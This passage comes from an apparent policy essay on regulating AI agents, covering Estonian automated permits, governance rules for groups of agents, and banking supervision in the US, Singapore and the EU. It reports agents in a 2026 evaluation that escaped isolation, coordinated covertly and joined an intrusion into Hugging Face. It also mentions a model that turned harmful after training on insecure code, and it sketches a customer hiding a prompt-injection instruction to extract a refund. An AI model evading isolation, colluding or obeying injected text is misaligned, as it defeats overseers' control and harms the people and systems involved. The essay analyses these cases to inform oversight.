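An earlier Estonian failure is a better test. The country's Environmental Board used an automated system that could grant a permit within seconds of an application, and it issued tens of thousands of permits a year. Some were for land in a "green network", an area that planners had marked out to protect connections between natural habitats. The municipality had not specified how to protect the area, so the Board had broad discretion. Pilving, a judge of Estonia's Supreme Court, explains in slides on the case that nobody had programmed the system to consider the area's requirements.

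The Supreme Court declared the permits unlawful. It held that an automated decision is an administrative act, so the ordinary principles of administrative procedure apply. The system seems to have been conventional software that followed fixed rules, so the case is evidence about automation in general, not AI agents in particular.

The argument from waste holds up poorly in this test. The system was a great success when judged by speed. A target for outcomes would have helped only if it had included protecting the green network, and nobody had defined what that required. An AI agent might have noticed the gap and referred the application to an official, but it might also have invented a condition or ignored the problem.

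On control, the ruling gives both sides some support. The court found the permits unlawful without a new statute, as advocates of adaptation would expect. But it acted only after the Board had issued them and someone had complained. The law had not required anyone to check beforehand which permits needed judgement.

The case best fits Pahlka's emphasis on capacity. A municipality left a gap in its plan, and the Board automated decisions that needed a person to fill it. Assigning officials to those decisions need not have been expensive. If the Board issued 30,000 permits a year, 5 per cent of them concerned such land, and each of those took an official two hours, the work would take 3,000 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. The Board could have kept automating the rest.

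This also strengthens the objection to the Estonian bill. The bill would let agencies automate decisions however much discretion they involve, which leaves the choice to the same kind of agency that got it wrong here. The ministry's safeguard, a chance for the affected person to object, might not have helped, because an applicant who receives a permit has no reason to object, even if the permit harms a forest.

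### Rules for groups of agents

The argument from control is stronger for large groups of agents than for one agent in a payments department. During OpenAI's evaluations in July 2026, about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. Törnberg concludes that testing agents one at a time is not enough, because a group's behaviour also depends on the rules under which its members interact.

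He derives seven principles for such rules from research on human institutions, including Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. He himself applies them to science, where agents now write and review papers. The last column of the table extends them to the accounts-payable company.

| Principle | In a journal for agents | In accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Those who benefit must contribute | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | A department that sends more proposals supplies more reviewers |
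| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal | A supplier can appeal against a refused payment |
| Different functions are separate | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound, and others judge its importance | One person checks an invoice, and another decides whom to pay first |
| Judgements are independent | Reviewers use different models and do not see each other's verdicts first | A second model checks the invoice before seeing the agent's answer |
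| Criticism leads to correction | Agents earn rewards for replicating or refuting published work | Staff search past payments for errors and correct whatever relied on them |
| People set the direction | People choose the research goals, and agents choose the methods | Managers set the budget and acceptable risk |
| The institution learns | Researchers compare rules and revise them | The company tests its approval rules and changes those that fail |

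Törnberg expects some of these rules not to work as intended. For example, if operators earn credits for reviewing, they may produce superficial reviews or collude. He therefore proposes testing the principles in experiments that place populations of agents with the same models, tasks and resources under different rules.

Researchers could set up 40 groups of agents, require reviewing in half of them, plant known errors in the papers, and count how many each group finds. To see whether one measure weakens the other, they could also hide reviewers' verdicts from one another in half the groups with required reviewing and half of those without. Such clean comparisons are almost impossible with human organisations, which differ in their staff and history as well as their rules. Törnberg would separately measure whether the agents stay within the goals people set, since a rule that helps them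 find more errors could also make it easier for them to coordinate without permission.

This is a research programme, and Törnberg reports no results from it. He has built a journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, which applies five of the principles and records what happens in a public log. He declares an interest in the idea as the journal's designer and operator. Even the rule that worked best across forty groups might fail with the next model, because groups running on one model may all share its tendencies. An experiment with agents alone would also leave out the clerks, suppliers and auditors who have to work with the rules in a company.

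### Why normal legal methods may not suffice

Törnberg's experiments concern rules that an organisation could adopt on its own. Hadfield argues that the law itself needs new machinery, because the most advanced AI models lack three things on which regulators usually rely:

- **A known use.** A medical device has a purpose that a regulator can examine, but people can build almost anything on a general-purpose model.
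- **An understood mechanism.** Engineers can trace a fault in an aircraft's autopilot to code that someone wrote. Nobody can do this reliably for a large model. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on examples of insecure computer code, and it also began to give murderous advice about unhappy marriages.
- **Public knowledge.** Researchers can buy a car and crash it, but they cannot rebuild a leading model, and trade secrecy protects much of what its developer knows.

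Hadfield would therefore begin with laws that let governments find out which models and agents exist and who is responsible for them. Besides her register of advanced models, she wants a public register of agents. A supplier suing a company over a contract can look up where to deliver the legal papers, but if an agent made the contract, the supplier may not know who was behind it. Registration would tell the supplier whom to sue, and officials could revoke a dangerous agent's registration to shut it out of the market.

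Cybernetica's criticism of the Estonian plan also applies to Hadfield's register, which is useless if one agent can impersonate another. Hadfield also thinks agents may eventually need to be able to own property and be sued in their own right. Desai and Riedl would oppose that step, but the register does not depend on it.

Hadfield's most ambitious proposal is a "regulatory market", which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a lower accident rate for driverless cars than for human drivers. It would then license private regulators, which would compete to develop detailed requirements and tests. Each AI company would have to choose one of these regulators. Hadfield hopes this would attract money and expertise that public agencies lack, while elected governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

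AI companies, including Clark's, would be the private regulators' customers and would have an obvious reason to choose the most lenient one. Government licensing is meant to prevent that, but officials must judge whether a private regulator is achieving the required result. They can count car accidents, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a model had made it easier to build a biological weapon, another of Hadfield's examples. The scheme is thus least reliable where governments most lack the knowledge it is supposed to supply.

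Hadfield makes a good case that governments need to know more about advanced models, even if AI changes society more slowly than she expects. Her argument applies less to a company that uses an agent for one familiar task. The accounts-payable company does not understand its agent's inner workings either, but it knows what the agent is for, can test it on old invoices, and can deny it access to the bank.

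### What reform could take away

Officials who remove a step to avoid delay may also remove a protection for the people affected by a decision. The Estonian proposal keeps the right to object to an automated penalty, but people can use it only if they understand the notice and answer in time. The proposal also lets agencies skip the hearing when a change does not affect anyone's rights, such as a routine data update. But a wrong address in a government register can later cause someone to lose a benefit, so agencies cannot always tell in advance which updates are harmless.

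Estonia has stricter rules for platform work. In November 2026 parliament passed a law requiring companies such as Bolt and Wolt to have a human make any decision to suspend a driver's or courier's account. ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers* reports that workers can also demand a human review of automated decisions and must receive an answer within 14 days. It is reasonable to treat a suspension differently from a library fine, which is a nuisance, because losing an account can mean losing a livelihood. The objection to the administrative bill is that it leaves such distinctions to each agency.

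Reformers can reply that existing procedures hurt people too. Pahlka cites research by the political scientist Joe Soss, who found that people who take part in means-tested benefit programmes become less likely to vote, because they take their treatment there as typical of government. A fair comparison therefore sets a proposed change against the existing procedure as people experience it, including those who give up halfway. The harm existing procedures do is a good reason to simplify an application form but a weaker reason to remove an appeal, which people need most when the simpler process has led to a mistake.

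Vendors are likely to gain from many of these reforms. Pahlka worked with California's unemployment agency in 2020 and found that none of its 5,000 staff understood how all its computer systems worked together. She says most officials, when asked how they might use AI, ask their vendors. An agency in that position could not judge whether a vendor's agent had achieved the result in its contract, especially if the vendor also supplied the figures. Ilves and colleagues would keep the register of agents, the audit mechanisms and the power to shut agents down under public control. This would help only if the agency employed people who knew how to use them.

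Reform can also concentrate power. A minister who wants to apply a law unfairly now needs the cooperation of many officials, some of whom may refuse or tell a journalist. If one system makes the decisions, whoever sets its targets needs far fewer people to agree. This is one reason O'Keefe and colleagues want government agents to refuse illegal orders. Ilves and colleagues point out that a complete log of decisions makes it harder for a local official to demand a bribe, so reform could reduce petty corruption while concentrating power at the top. That danger is greater under Ilves and colleagues' proposal to let agents adjust detailed rules with little or no human intervention, because parliament would have approved only the general goal.

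Safeguards may also arrive late. Liberties (2026), a report by a civil liberties network, criticises Estonia for introducing new or expanded surveillance capabilities before parliament had acted. These capabilities are not AI agents, but the case shows that even a country with strong digital institutions can deploy a system before settling the rules for it.

Finally, a reform may be hard to undo, especially if an agency has replaced its caseworkers with an outcome contract. Advocates of restructuring can answer that old procedures are also hard to undo, and that reforms can start small. Estonia, for example, has decided to begin with one agent per person, and the minister responsible said the government would see how that worked before going further. But the trial will show little about companies, which may run hundreds of agents at once.

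## How regulators have treated agents so far

Estonia is unusual in planning a statute on agents. Regulators elsewhere have mostly responded in one of three ways. Some extend existing rules to agents, so that a bank has the same duties whether a person or an agent does the work. Some exclude agents from a rule, so that it neither permits nor forbids what they do. Others write rules specific to agents, with controls that human workers never needed. Extending a rule fits agents into existing institutions, while writing a new one usually restructures institutions for them. Excluding agents from a rule can lead to either result, depending on which other rules cover them.

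The texts also differ in legal force. A company that breaks a statute can face a fine, whereas supervisory guidance describes what officials consider good practice, and an industry white paper is only advice. Banking is a good field for comparing them because bank supervisors in several countries have addressed agents and banks already have strict controls on payments.

### The American exclusion

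On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or makes a bad decision because it relied on a model, such as a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. The regulators were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which the OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026), its Bulletin 2026-13.

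Under the guidance, a bank normally validates a model before first using it, then monitors whether it still performs as expected. The most consequential models get the most thorough checks. The people checking the models need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

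A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance is not binding, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, although regulators may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from managing model risk badly.

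Both sides can cite the footnote in their favor. Advocates of adaptation can point out that it directs banks to controls they already have. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

Advocates of restructuring can reply that the regulators would not have excluded agents if the rules for models suited them. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) had already argued that frameworks for model risk assume static, well-specified algorithms and one-time validation, and that language models and groups of trading agents do not fit those assumptions. The new guidance partly meets this criticism by calling for continued monitoring and tying the frequency of validation to how often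 a model changes.

The definition of a model is a greater obstacle. Under the guidance, a model turns data into "quantitative estimates", but a payments agent sends money. Even without the footnote, a bank would have to decide whether an agent that matches an invoice to an order is estimating anything. The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules without using statistical or economic theory, so it might not cover a simple scripted agent with access to a bank account.

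The regulators gave a narrower reason for the exclusion, which was that the technology is changing fast. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* accepts this reason and says the technology changes too quickly for any fixed framework. On this reading, the regulators faced the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma and chose to wait. The footnote therefore supports adaptation as a temporary measure, but it doesn't show that the regulators think existing governance is good enough.

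Waiting creates problems for banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to sort out many concerns about agentic AI for themselves. They may have to do so even when agents are used for important decisions. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC has indicated that banks may consider expanding their use of agents for "material financial decisions", but has warned that validation methods are still developing.

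### The missing request for information

In April the regulators also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI, including agents, in particular. Agencies use such requests to collect comments before deciding whether to act, and the requests themselves impose no rules (The Daily Record, 2026). This one was still only planned in June and had apparently not appeared by early December, so its questions are unknown.

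The FDIC has also issued a request about how it examines banks' information technology. This does not replace the promised request on model risk. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the new request lists agentic AI among the technologies changing the threats banks face. The FDIC asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of a technology from a properly controlled experiment, which matters to a bank that wants to try an agent on a small scale.

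Meanwhile, regulators have been questioning banks privately about agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, lists some of the questions. Regulators ask what limits banks place on agents, how banks approve and monitor agents' actions, and whether they can audit agents' decisions. They also ask what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people take part in key decisions, and how a bank can shut an agent down. An examiner could ask all of these questions about human clerks, except the one about shutting an agent down.

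### What national bank examiners look for

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners are to consider how agents affect risks that banks already manage, such as fraud and privacy, instead of treating AI as a separate category of risk.

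The OCC's framework sorts uses of AI into four illustrative risk tiers based on seven factors. These are the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well anyone can explain the output, and where the system came from. Tier 1 carries the most risk and Tier 4 the least, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Technical sophistication does not decide the tier. For example, the OCC says a simple agent authorised to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

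The framework also distinguishes a person who approves an action before it happens from one who watches an agent and can step in. In either role, the person needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to refuse or stop an action. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* adds that a high volume of approvals, or too little time to intervene, may undermine oversight. An examiner could therefore object to an approval step that formally satisfies the maker-checker rule but gives the checker only a few seconds per payment.

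Some of the suggested controls are familiar, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs. Others suit software better than human clerks: limits on how many actions an agent can take in a given time, and automatic cut-offs for an agent that is running normally but doing the wrong thing. Banks may also need enough records to reconstruct an agent's inputs, tool use and approvals, and any changes to the system.

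Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes a stricter approach. Before deploying an agent, a bank may document the agent's purpose in testable terms, and may then treat anything the agent does outside that purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. An agent approved only to answer questions about balances would fail this test if it issued a refund the customer was owed. A clerk who made a correct payment without authority would fail it too, so this part of the framework extends an old principle.

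Advocates of restructuring can also find support in the framework. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* reports that the OCC recognises that controls built for traditional technology may not be adequate for agents. It suggests, for example, that conventional validation may be insufficient for a system that gives different answers to similar prompts or depends on an outside company's model. The framework keeps the bank's duties in place but encourages changes to its controls.

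It may affect banks more than its legal status suggests. Mayer Brown notes that the language is largely permissive, with many uses of "may" and "could". But a bank that knows what examiners are likely to ask has a reason to prepare answers. Law firms have advised banks to do so, though they earn fees from that work.

State supervisors have a similar document. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, although many of the largest are national banks, which the OCC supervises.

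### Singapore's checks before an action

Singapore has produced more material specifically for agents. IMDA's voluntary framework, which applies to any industry, advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy before deploying it, keep people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

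In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines that extend ordinary risk management to AI, including agents. A financial institution would keep an inventory of its AI systems and assess each one by its impact, its complexity, and how much the institution relies on it. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for oversight, and controls would apply throughout a system's life. MAS guidelines are not law, but how well an institution follows them can affect how risky MAS considers it.

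MAS went further on 3 July 2026 with *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes as an industry white paper published with financial institutions and technology companies. SAFR is a proposal and imposes no duties. Fintech News Singapore explains that it covers agents that act on their own, such as by starting payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications, but not systems that only make recommendations.

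Under SAFR, an agent proposes an action, and a checkpoint verifies and records it before it is executed. The blog Charltons Quantum says this is meant to keep the agent within a mandate, policies and risk limits that the institution has already set. Some proposals trigger review by a person. For instance, a bank might let an agent make payments of up to $1,000 to known suppliers but have an employee review larger ones.

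A record made before execution helps an auditor because it can include proposals that the checkpoint refused. The auditor could then spot an agent that often tries to exceed its limits, even if it never succeeds.

FinTech Global's *MAS moves to rein in autonomous AI agents in finance* reports that agents now do more work on their own, at a speed that makes hands-on supervision impractical. SAFR therefore relies on software for much of the checking. This resembles the maker-checker rule, with a program as the checker. But if the mandate limits the amount of a payment and not its purpose, a small fraudulent payment will still pass the check.

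A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes the change as a move towards controls at the point where a system acts. By contrast, American guidance on model risk focuses on whether a bank has validated a model, which has to be checked again for each new version. A checkpoint that blocks payments above $1,000 works the same way after the vendor replaces the model. The new version still needs testing, though, because it might choose the wrong supplier more often while staying below the limit.

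### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding and has no separate category for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, so it extends a general rule to them. But most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are certain products and safety components, and systems for uses in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent does not become high-risk merely by acting on its own.

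Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but this duty will not apply before December 2027. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

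These articles cover most of what a reviewer needs, but they set no minimum time per case and generally do not require a person to approve each action. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where at least two people must usually verify a match before anyone acts on it.

Banks can meet some of the Act's other duties through rules they already follow, which leaves much of their internal governance unchanged. A bank that uses a high-risk system fulfils its duty to monitor it by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. It keeps the system's logs with the records that law already requires. A bank that develops such a system can meet most of the duty to have a quality management system by following the same governance rules, but it must still make separate arrangements for managing the system's risks, monitoring it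 after release and reporting serious incidents. These provisions do not exempt banks from the duty in Article 14 to design high-risk systems for oversight.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents strain three assumptions behind the Act: that someone can define a system's limits when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that it is clear which people or companies are responsible for what. Their example is an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude ran an office vending machine. The agent lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version with better models and oversight did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

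A test in Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to what happened at the newspaper. Two sites cannot show how often this occurs, but the case shows why an assessment before release may not be enough for an agent that meets new people and new requests. It also casts doubt on the Act's measures of performance, such as accuracy and robustness, because an agent can do some parts of a job well and fail unpredictably at others.

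Another difficulty is that responsibility for an agent is divided. One company may develop the model, another may build the agent, and a bank may use it. Gardhouse and colleagues think agents widen the existing gaps in what each company knows. National authorities and the EU's AI Office divide enforcement between them, and it requires technical expertise that governments struggle to afford. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that policymakers need to change course soon.

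They argue that the oversight duty does not suit systems intended to work largely without people. That is persuasive if "oversight" means reading each output, but Article 14 asks for measures that match a system's autonomy, so officials could accept enforced limits and continuous monitoring for some agents. New guidance or technical standards might settle this without amending the Act. The European Commission can also add high-risk uses within the eight listed areas. But guidance can do little if the problem is that the Act divides responsibility in the wrong way.

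### Britain, India and the Financial Stability Board

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the rules that make named senior managers accountable. Firms must follow these rules, but they have to work out for themselves what the rules mean for an agent.

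In August 2024, the Reserve Bank of India published a draft that would require lenders to independently validate the models they use in lending, whether built or bought. The draft is closer to the American guidance on model risk than to SAFR, because it concerns the quality of a model rather than permission for each action. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, has proposed sound practices for the use of AI. It cannot impose them on banks, so any legal effect would have to come from national regulators.

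| Text | How it treats agents | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance on model risk, April 2026 | Leaves them outside and refers banks to their own governance | No |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Gives examiners questions specific to generative and agentic AI, under existing duties | No |
| MAS proposed guidelines | Extend AI risk management to agents | No, but they can influence supervision |
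| SAFR | Proposes controls specific to agents | No |
| IMDA framework | Gives advice specific to agents | No |
| EU AI Act | Extends general AI rules to agents | Yes, with most duties limited to high-risk systems |
| UK Consumer Duty and accountability rules | Extend to firms that use agents | Yes |

The texts in the table written specifically for agents are all non-binding, and the binding ones were written for AI systems or financial firms in general. Non-binding texts are easier to revise, but a bank can usually decline to adopt an agent-specific control it finds expensive, unless a supervisor decides that leaving it out is unsafe under older law.

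### A customer refund

Suppose a customer tells her bank that it charged her the same $35 fee twice. The bank's AI agent reads her message, checks her account, proposes a refund and sends it. No employee sees the refund before the money arrives. The steps would be the same at a bank in Singapore or the EU.

US guidance on model risk does not apply to the agent. If the bank is a national bank, an OCC examiner could ask whether the agent's documented purpose includes issuing refunds, whether the bank can reconstruct what the agent did, and who can stop it. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that payment bots acting on their own belong in the riskiest tier. But a mistaken $35 credit to an existing customer does little harm, and the bank may be able to reverse it, which suggests a lower tier for this agent.

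The examiner's assessment depends largely on whether it covers one refund or all of them. If the agent sends 2,000 such refunds a day, it pays out $70,000 daily, and one repeated mistake could affect every payment. The guidance on model risk excludes agents, but a careful bank would still follow its advice to consider risks across models as well as one at a time.

A bank could also avoid the question by denying the agent this power. As an example of good drafting, the law firm Mayer Brown suggests a contract that lets a customer service agent answer questions and schedule appointments but not issue refunds. The OCC does not require such a restriction.

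A Singapore bank that adopted SAFR would begin with a mandate, which might let the agent refund a duplicate fee of up to $50, once, to the account that paid it. The checkpoint would confirm from the bank's own ledger that the fee appears twice and that nobody has refunded it, then record the proposal and release the money. A request for $350 would go to an employee. SAFR provides this structure, but the bank still has to choose sensible limits and make sure the employee has time to investigate.

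The EU AI Act does not list issuing refunds as a high-risk use, so Article 14 would not normally apply to this agent even after that article takes effect. It could apply if the bank also used the agent to assess customers' creditworthiness, which is a listed use. In either case, the bank must tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system unless that is obvious, and it must still comply with payments and data protection law. The developer of the underlying model may have its own duties.

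| Question | United States | Singapore | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules on AI require a person to approve the $35 refund? | No | No | No |
| What would the AI-specific texts add? | An examiner may ask about purpose, limits, records and shutdown | SAFR would check and record the refund before payment | A notice that the customer is dealing with AI |
| What is left open? | The risk tier and the acceptable error rate | The limits, and whether the bank adopts SAFR at all | How much oversight a powerful agent needs if it is not high-risk |

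The three jurisdictions would handle a prompt injection differently. In this attack, someone uses text the agent reads to change what it does. A dishonest customer might, for example, hide an instruction in her message telling the agent to refund $3,500. An OCC examiner may ask how the bank defends against such attacks, but cannot cite the bank for violating the framework. The Singapore checkpoint would block the payment or refer it to an employee, because the amount exceeds the mandate and the ledger shows no such fee. In the EU, the Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems would not apply, so the bank would have to rely on other law and its own controls.

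A wrongful refusal is harder to catch because a checkpoint that examines only proposed payments is not triggered when the agent tells a customer she is owed nothing. The bank would have to treat the refusal itself as an action, or have people recheck a sample of refused claims. The OCC framework addresses part of this problem by drawing attention to false statements about fees and to ways of compensating customers. As the National Law Review points out, using AI does not change the bank's legal obligations. But the customer may not complain a second time, in which case the bank's records will not show the refusal as an error.

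### Evidence of effect

No regulator appears to have published evidence that any of these texts has reduced errors by agents. The November framework and SAFR are too recent for such evidence, and Article 14 does not yet apply. The private questions to American banks show that supervisors are paying attention, but they do not show that banks have improved their controls. Utah's prescription trial has faults, but it has produced counts of cases in which doctors disagreed with the AI.

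Lawsuits may provide information sooner. A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker, found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. That period starts before the release of ChatGPT, when there were presumably few such cases. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of small losses, because hardly anyone sues over $35.

A supervisor could collect better evidence without a new statute. It could ask ten banks that use refund agents to each have people recheck 1,000 randomly chosen claims, including refusals, and report the errors in the same format. It could then compare banks that check each payment against a mandate with banks that rely on employees' approval. The comparison would be imperfect because banks that choose stricter controls may also be better managed. To reduce this problem, a bank could introduce checkpoints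 in a randomly chosen half of its branches and compare the two groups before extending the checkpoints to the rest.
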